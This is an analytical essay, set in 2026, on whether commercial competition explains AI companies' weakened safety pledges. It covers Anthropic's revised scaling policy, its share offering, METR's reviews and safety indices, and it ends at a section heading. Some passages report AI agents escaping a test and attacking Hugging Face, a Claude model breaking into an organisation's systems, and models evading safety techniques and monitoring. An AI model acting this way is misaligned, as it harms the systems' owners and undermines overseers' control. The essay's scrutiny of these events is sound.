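OpenAI replied to California that every major lab struggles to control its agents. Anthropic had also pointed to the rest of the industry in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. The old promise, the new one and the company's reasons are all public, so outsiders can check how much competition explains the decision.

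### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level needed, called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, the company would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

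Suppose Northmoor had made the same promise, and its next model would probably be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The next level requires security that can keep criminals from stealing such a model, and that security won't be ready for six months. Northmoor would have to wait, even if a rival launched a similar model in the meantime.

Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* overstates the promise by describing it as categorical, with "no judgment call required". Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a level and whether the safeguards were good enough. The 2023 text also had an exception for an emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the US government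 to regulate. This exception predates the similar clause OpenAI added in April 2025. Still, stopping was the default, and Anthropic would have had to justify continuing.

### What the 2026 version removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed Anthropic's commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Time magazine reported that the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

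In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also lists recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic commits to do alone. Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic has published a report, but publishing one doesn't oblige the company to stop anything.

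Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its own list of versions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a new threshold for AI that automates AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company can have good technical reasons to redraw a threshold as people learn more about what models can do. But if it does so when its models are getting close to that threshold, outsiders need to see the reasons.

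Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had dropped the pause commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. When it announced the change, the company presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

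Anthropic may also have had a legal reason, although it didn't give one. California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect that January, so a promise to pause was no longer purely voluntary, and a cautious lawyer would have wanted to narrow it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also criticized the original policy for focusing on future catastrophes and neglecting ordinary harms such as chatbot errors.

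Public evidence shows that Anthropic withdrew the promise, but not that it had broken it by February. Breaking it would have meant training a new model after the previous one's capabilities had exceeded the company's safeguards. An internal forecast that the next model would trigger a pause would be much more damaging than the revision itself, because it would show that Anthropic removed the rule just as it was about to apply.

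### The argument from less careful rivals

Anthropic's defence was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument needs three premises:

- Less careful developers would carry on at much the same speed if Anthropic stopped.
- Anthropic can do useful safety research and influence other companies and governments only while its models are among the best.
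- The danger Anthropic adds by carrying on is smaller than the danger it removes.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if Northmoor is the first company to build a very powerful AI and 20% if a rival is. If Northmoor pauses, a rival will be first and the risk is 20%. If Northmoor continues, it has a 40% chance of being first, which lowers the risk to 16%.

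But Northmoor's products may also make its rivals hurry. If that raises every company's risk by a quarter, including Northmoor's, the overall risk is back at 20% and Northmoor has achieved nothing by continuing. The argument also gets weaker as Northmoor becomes more like its rivals. If Northmoor's risk is 18% instead of 10%, continuing lowers the overall risk only to 19.2%, and a 5% increase from hurrying would more than cancel the benefit. So a company that relies on this argument can't relax its precautions very far without losing its reason to compete.

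It is hard to know how rivals would respond to a real pause. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed within a day. OpenAI also halted some of its training that summer because of its own incidents. These events make it less certain that every rival would have continued while Anthropic paused, but they don't show that these companies would have waited, and Chinese developers might not have.

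Anthropic's new rule, as Time described it, leaves one situation in which the company would hold back. Without that exception, this kind of defence would excuse the company in every situation and so would be empty.

| | Leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant | Leaders think it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads the race | Delay | Continue |
| Anthropic is level or behind | Continue | Continue |

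It makes sense to ask more of a leader, because in race models a company with a large lead has time for precautions. The problem is the lower-left cell of the table, which allows Anthropic to continue even if its own leaders expect a significant risk of catastrophe. Leads are also short. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's models struggling against OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, so the duty to delay could begin and end within months. Anthropic itself decides whether the duty applies, and it would lose by delaying. A rule that named a measurable lead, such as three months on tests run by an outsider, would be much easier to enforce.

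A profit-seeking firm could also argue that pausing alone is useless because rivals won't follow, so the argument on its own is almost no evidence of motive. But if a company believes the argument, it should want a law that makes rivals pause too, even an expensive one.

Anthropic's own draft of a federal AI law, which leaked in October, is therefore a useful test. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft turned existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like. He said ideas about pacing AI development were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people understand a circulated bill to be what its author is asking for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*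 (2026), he judged the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

Cimino's excuse is reasonable for Amodei's essay, which was only a month old. It is less convincing for the pause, because Anthropic had been blaming the lack of regulation for eight months and could have asked for a rule requiring every developer to stop under the conditions it once set for itself. The draft is some evidence against the company's sincerity, though a lobbyist who wanted a strong law might also start with one that could pass.

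The Pentagon dispute counts in Anthropic's favour. In the same month that it dropped the pause, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic was still fighting that designation in court when it filed to sell shares, and it warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away.

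A company that always chose revenue would probably have signed the military's terms. Anthropic's refusal may have pleased staff and some customers, but the company could not count on that to make up for losing the federal government as a customer. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic has principles about how customers use its models than that it is willing to delay building them.

### The statement of 18 November

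The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed alongside Altman and Russell. On 18 November 2026 it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which makes several charges against Anthropic in three sentences. The charges need different kinds of evidence.

| Wording | Kind of charge | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" | Inconsistency | The company's warnings and its plans |
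| It "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" | Profit-seeking, if the branding is insincere | Signs that its leaders don't believe what they say about safety |
| It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | Inconsistency | The old and new policies |
| It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation" | Profit-seeking | The rules it wanted and whom they would burden |
| It is making a "reckless attempt to amass power" | Recklessness, and a motive other than money | How big the risk was, what leaders knew and what they did about it |

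The charge of inconsistency has the best support. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, although it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it announced the change in a blog post. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also pointed out that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. A company can consistently warn of a technology and build it if the argument about less careful rivals is right, so anyone who makes this charge also has to answer that argument.

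The charge about branding has less support, at least where investors are concerned. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety because the company wanted to sound like a normal business. But Daniela Amodei, its president, praised its "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage hours before trading began. Neither the prospectus nor her remarks show whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Outsiders would need internal records to judge that, and no court has yet published any from Anthropic comparable to Brockman's notes.

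The organisers concede in their introduction that other companies are also racing to build superintelligence, referring to "Anthropic and its rivals". They say Anthropic is unique in portraying itself as a safety company and using that reputation for commercial and political ends. They don't claim that it is less safe than OpenAI or SpaceXAI, though a reader who sees only "not a safe AI company" might think they do.

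The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the longtime AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything". Shared politics is therefore unlikely to explain why they signed, and their reasons probably differed. An opponent of all AI regulation can object to Anthropic's lobbying, while someone who wants no superintelligence can object to its research, and they would dislike each other's remedies.

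Few of the signers have special knowledge of how Anthropic works. The economist Oliver Hart won his Nobel prize for work on contracts that can't cover every eventuality, which is relevant to whether a company's promises can bind it. The three Fields medallists have no comparable expertise. Some signers also have an interest in the outcome. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, and Sarah Gardner co-founded Heat Initiative, which had sued Anthropic six days earlier. The number of signers passed 1,000 within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), but anyone could sign through a web form.

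People who have worked at frontier developers are better placed to judge. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His complaint is about racing, not greed. Steven Adler, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They may think so because they consider it careless, or only because they expect it to build the most powerful AI first.

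*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) includes Anthropic's general reply to its critics. A spokesperson said the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially. GovAI provides some evidence for this, noting that frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But competitors that copy Anthropic's promises may also copy its decisions to withdraw them, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should commit to a pause that Anthropic wouldn't.

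Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement, while more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its value rose to about $1.76 trillion by the close of trading that day but had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. These prices reflect what investors expected to earn, which depended partly on their views of the whole AI market, so they don't help settle whether the signers were right.

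### What the share offering reveals about commercial pressure

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. These figures come from a filing of 2 November that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes rather than money spent.

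The operating loss puts little pressure on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, enough to cover a loss of that size every quarter for more than 50 years. It could therefore survive a training pause of several months, especially since it could keep selling its existing models.

Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its cash on hand and the entire proceeds of the offering would together cover less than a quarter of them. The company needs its sales to keep growing quickly, which is hard without better models, so a long pause could leave it paying for computing power it had no use for.

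It isn't clear whether Anthropic signed most of these contracts before or after it dropped the pause commitment in February. The contracts may be why it dropped the commitment, or dropping the commitment may have made it easier to take on such large obligations later. Either way, competition explains why Anthropic wanted more computing power, but its leaders chose to accept terms that would make stopping expensive.

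The prospectus is blunter about safety than most company documents. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. It said its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models (ones pursuing aims their developers did not intend) could undermine that work. It also said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

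Like the statement about insurance, these warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders knew than of whether they care. If a misaligned model later sabotages Anthropic's safety research, the company can't claim that nobody expected it.

### Whether outsiders can enforce the mission

Anthropic's stated public benefit purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

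Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders of such companies sue over this balance. They normally need to own 2% of the shares, which would have cost $30 billion at the offering price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public made it possible for much smaller stockholders to take Anthropic's directors to court.

Such a critic would probably lose. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of sound judgement would approve it. The argument about less careful rivals easily meets that standard. But if directors paused training for six months, the same rule would protect them from stockholders who wanted more profit. Delaware law therefore allows Anthropic to put safety first but doesn't require it.

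Ordinary shareholders can't easily force the company to act by voting either, because the founders' entity can outvote them on general matters. That makes it harder for the founders to blame shareholders if they choose revenue over safety. Customers, suppliers of computing power and employees who own shares still put commercial pressure on the founders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the board loyal to the company's mission through its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

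According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one elected by investors. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him if the board had split along those lines. The vacancy may have been temporary, but it shows that the right to appoint a majority gives the trust little power until the trustees use it.

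The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement governing the trust was not public when loops wrote. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which summarises a critique of the company, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. A case in which the trustees wanted to delay a model and the founders didn't would test that view. None is publicly known, which could mean that they have always agreed or that the trustees have never pressed for a delay.

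The law professor Roberto Tallarita anticipated much of this in an essay about Musk's suit against OpenAI. He argued that protecting a board from investors isn't enough, because someone also has to make sure the board doesn't stray from the mission. No contract can specify in advance whom to appoint or how to weigh safety against revenue, so he suggested that AI companies be as transparent as public companies and give outsiders both the power and an incentive to enforce the mission. Anthropic has now accepted much of that transparency. OpenAI has gone further on enforcement in one respect, because its agreement with California's attorney general gives a public official a say over its mission that no official has over Anthropic's.

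### METR's reviews and what Anthropic let it see

Anthropic promised outside review, among other measures, in place of the pause. METR, the evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, has reviewed parts of both risk reports Anthropic published in 2026.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of what people had learned about the model since its release.

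By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because both disclosures could make Anthropic look less safe, they are some evidence that it was not concerned only with appearances.

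In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

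This evidence partly weakens and partly supports the charge of recklessness. A company isn't reckless merely because it builds something that turns out to pose little danger for now. But if the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and Anthropic plans to improve them as fast as it can. It would be reckless to continue without better ways of noticing the danger, especially after a reviewer pointed out the problem.

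For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text. It cut nothing, even though the review was unflattering. That is better evidence of openness than the invitation to review, since Anthropic risked little by inviting METR while it kept a veto.

In September, Amodei had promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" without waiting for its competitors to do the same. METR published its first results from the closer access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

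The old commitment might have mattered in a disagreement like this one. Under the earlier policy, a model that crossed a threshold needed the next set of safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause if they weren't ready. METR's finding shows how much depended on Anthropic's own judgment of where its models stood relative to the thresholds. It doesn't show that the company escaped a pause, because the safeguards might have been ready.

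In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason fits a safety motive and a profit motive equally well, because information that would speed up a dangerous race also gives Anthropic an advantage. The new terms did let METR tell readers that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

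The access has already had one practical benefit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering records for METR in August, the company found transcripts its earlier search had missed. These included a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real organisation's systems, which came to light without anyone accusing the company of anything.

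Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The social ties cast more doubt on METR's agreement that the risk was low than on its criticisms, which friends of the company would have been tempted to soften. The revocable access is the bigger weakness, because METR is most likely to lose it after finding something that would justify a pause.

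## Scores that compare AI companies on safety

METR's reviews found weaknesses in how Anthropic assesses risk, but a review of one company can't show whether its rivals do better. Several groups have tried to compare companies by scoring many of them on the same questions.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete for many of the same researchers, chips and customers. Big differences in their safety scores would therefore suggest that the companies made different choices, and failings they all share would suggest a common cause, but only if the scores reflect what the companies do.

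### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The newest edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities;
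- current harms, including safety benchmarks, incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew well. They graded against absolute standards, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

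Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66 (C+) and led in five domains. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition, and the top score has barely changed since.

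Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five experts grade a domain and one of them marks a company a full letter lower, the company's overall score drops by about 0.03, as much as OpenAI lost. The institute had also added an expert and two indicators. One passage in its report still gives OpenAI a C+.

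xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to explain that way. Part of it may have come from xAI's failure to answer the survey, for the first time since the ratings began, but the experts also found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

### SaferAI's ratings and the White House commitments

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses more narrowly on what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process, and these four parts count equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary answer. Northmoor would get fewer points for writing that it "may consider" pausing after a failed test than for writing that it will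 pause.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42 may have scored well partly because it knew what SaferAI wanted to see. The scores predate Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

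In the White House study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Two of the researchers first scored everything separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 answers, or about seven per company. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Such disagreements are far too few to explain the gap between OpenAI's 25 and Apple's 4, but they could easily have changed the order of the top three.

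Some points were also easy to get. Four of the indicators are about labelling AI-generated audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full credit to companies that produced neither. They also reported two different averages for how well companies protect their model files, 17% and 22.9%. Giving one company, Palantir, full marks instead of zero would result in exactly that difference.

| Developer | White House commitments (information to December 2024) | SaferAI (December 2025) | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
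|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

### How long a safety report takes to appear

Overall scores combine many judgements, but anyone can check how long a company takes to publish a system card after releasing a model. The best-known case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced the model on 25 March 2025 as Google's "most intelligent AI model" and as an "experimental" version, and Google published no system card with it.

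In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on major public releases more powerful than existing models. It made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The Transformer newsletter article *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published such cards. Google's Tulsee Doshi said the company had not published a card because the release was experimental, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a copy of a TechCrunch story. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

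The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back the results until the model was available to everyone (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

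Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports Bankston's second explanation. In it, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. A longer report followed in late June, but in August 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

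The White House pledge set no deadline, so it isn't clear that Google broke it. But calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay, because the harm a model can do depends on who can use it, not on its label, and by mid-April Google was offering this one widely to American college students.

Other developers' records are uneven too.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
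| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | With the release, but about as brief as Google's | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None, because OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release, despite a promise to share test results | Not applicable |

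Within a year, OpenAI published one model's card 87 days after release, published cards for two others on the day of release, and published none for a fourth. Competition was fierce throughout, so it can't fully explain these differences. A company could also easily improve its record on the table's measure by publishing a thin card on the day of release, which counts as no delay.

A late model card is weak evidence of motive, because a company would probably publish late whether it had rushed its tests to beat a rival or had tested carefully and left the write-up to an overworked team. If Google's records showed that the tests themselves were unfinished on 25 March, that would be much stronger evidence that it had put speed first.

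Publishing model cards on time has since become normal. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released a preview in November 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it, so a punctual card from one of these companies now shows little more than compliance with the law. The law doesn't count giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation as deployment, so companies could still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

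The more important delay may now come before release, when a company's staff are using a model that outsiders haven't finished testing. In its survey answers, OpenAI said that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The experts could criticise OpenAI on this point only because it had answered the question, and other companies may also have used models widely in-house before outside testing was complete.

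### What the scores leave out

All three ratings depend mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks.

Scoring companies on what they publish and report can favour those that write well. Suppose Northmoor hires two people to write a 60-page framework and answer surveys, while a rival spends the same money on two more testers and publishes nothing. Northmoor would get the better score, even if its rival's models were safer. Publishing a plan isn't the same as being careful, but it is useful because it lets outsiders read and criticise the plan.

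Anthropic's grades may show this effect. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+ for its safety framework. By July 2026 the grade had risen to a B−, although Anthropic had since dropped its pause commitment. The experts valued the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds and its provision for outside review. One of them also thought that dropping the commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The new expert on the panel could account for some of the rise, but a company that commits to publishing reports instead of pausing can expect to do well on an index that rewards publishing.

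OpenAI's scores are just as hard to reconcile with its record. It ranked first in the White House study, which covered a period when it spent a week testing GPT-4o and closed two safety teams. Wang and colleagues did not give it the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was one point out of 30, and only two companies earned it.

The AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict the ranking, because the risk assessment domain mainly covers how widely a company tests its models, rather than whether it can contain them during a test. But the ranking would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how safely OpenAI ran its tests.

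A good grade is also little evidence of a company's motives, because greedy and careful leaders would both want one. Stelling and colleagues warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A developer that only wanted to sell to cautious banks might score very well, while a conscientious start-up with ten employees might fail for lack of paperwork.

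### Whether the raters agree

Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two of the main developers in all three ratings. The raters disagree more about Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, whereas SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described its threat scenarios and its plans for monitoring released models more explicitly, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also credits safety research, which helps Google DeepMind. Which company compares better therefore depends on whether binding language or published research matters more.

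The agreement at the top is less impressive than it looks because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, although its own experts did the grading. If SaferAI had overlooked something in Meta's framework, the institute's experts might well have missed it too.

The seven experts may also share an outlook. They include Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk against OpenAI, David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation. An expert who thought superintelligence was far-fetched would probably have graded the existential safety domain very differently. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether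 the company answered the institute's survey.

But that would have changed the marks more than the ranking. If the institute had left out existential safety, the five main developers would still have finished in the same order. The panel also includes Robert Trager and Sharon Li, academics who specialise in governance and in the reliability of AI systems. A stronger test would be to give the same evidence, without company names, to a second panel, made up of engineers from aviation or medicine who had taken no position on AI.

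### What low scores for everyone show

No developer scores well on the AI Safety Index or with SaferAI, which could mean commercial pressure holds all of them back or the graders are strict. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop them, and they describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean it does a third of what a responsible company would do.

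They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best answer that any of the twelve had given on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

No developer has done the things that would earn the 49 points above the overall maximum of 51%, and the low marks there may reflect strict grading or undeveloped science. The 33 points between 18% and 51% are harder to excuse, because at least one company has done each of the things that earn them.

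The gap is widest in governance, where improvement doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint an executive in charge of risk at any time, yet only Anthropic described a similar post, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Commercial pressure could explain this, since an independent risk officer may delay a launch. Some companies' small size and youth could also contribute, but Microsoft and Amazon are large and well established, and they scored 24% and 22% for governance.

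To show that commercial pressure was the cause, a study would have to compare these companies with developers that face less of it, such as a publicly funded laboratory building similar models. These ratings cover only companies. On the AI Safety Index, as in the White House study, the companies competing hardest scored best, while Mistral, which is not among the leading developers, came last.

The companies' own documents are better evidence for the industry-wide claim than the scores are, because they don't depend on how strictly a grader marks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, those four companies, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, indicate in their frameworks that they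 consider how much risk their models add to the risk rivals' models already pose.

Lowering standards in response to competition can be reasonable. If a rival's model already gives the same help with cyberattacks as Northmoor's, releasing Northmoor's adds little danger. But if Northmoor drops a safeguard for that reason, the rival can cite Northmoor's decision to justify dropping the next one, and the whole industry can become much less safe even though each step looked small. The clauses show that six large developers have left themselves room to lower their standards in this way, but not how often any of them has done it.

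## What company files showed about Ford and the tobacco industry

AI companies' published frameworks show what the companies have allowed themselves to do. Outsiders need internal files to learn what the companies did and why, and few of those files are public. Lawsuits over the Ford Pinto and cigarettes made far more company files public. The most famous Pinto document was poor evidence for the claims people used it to support, but the cigarette files convinced a judge that a whole industry had lied for money.

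### The memo that priced a life

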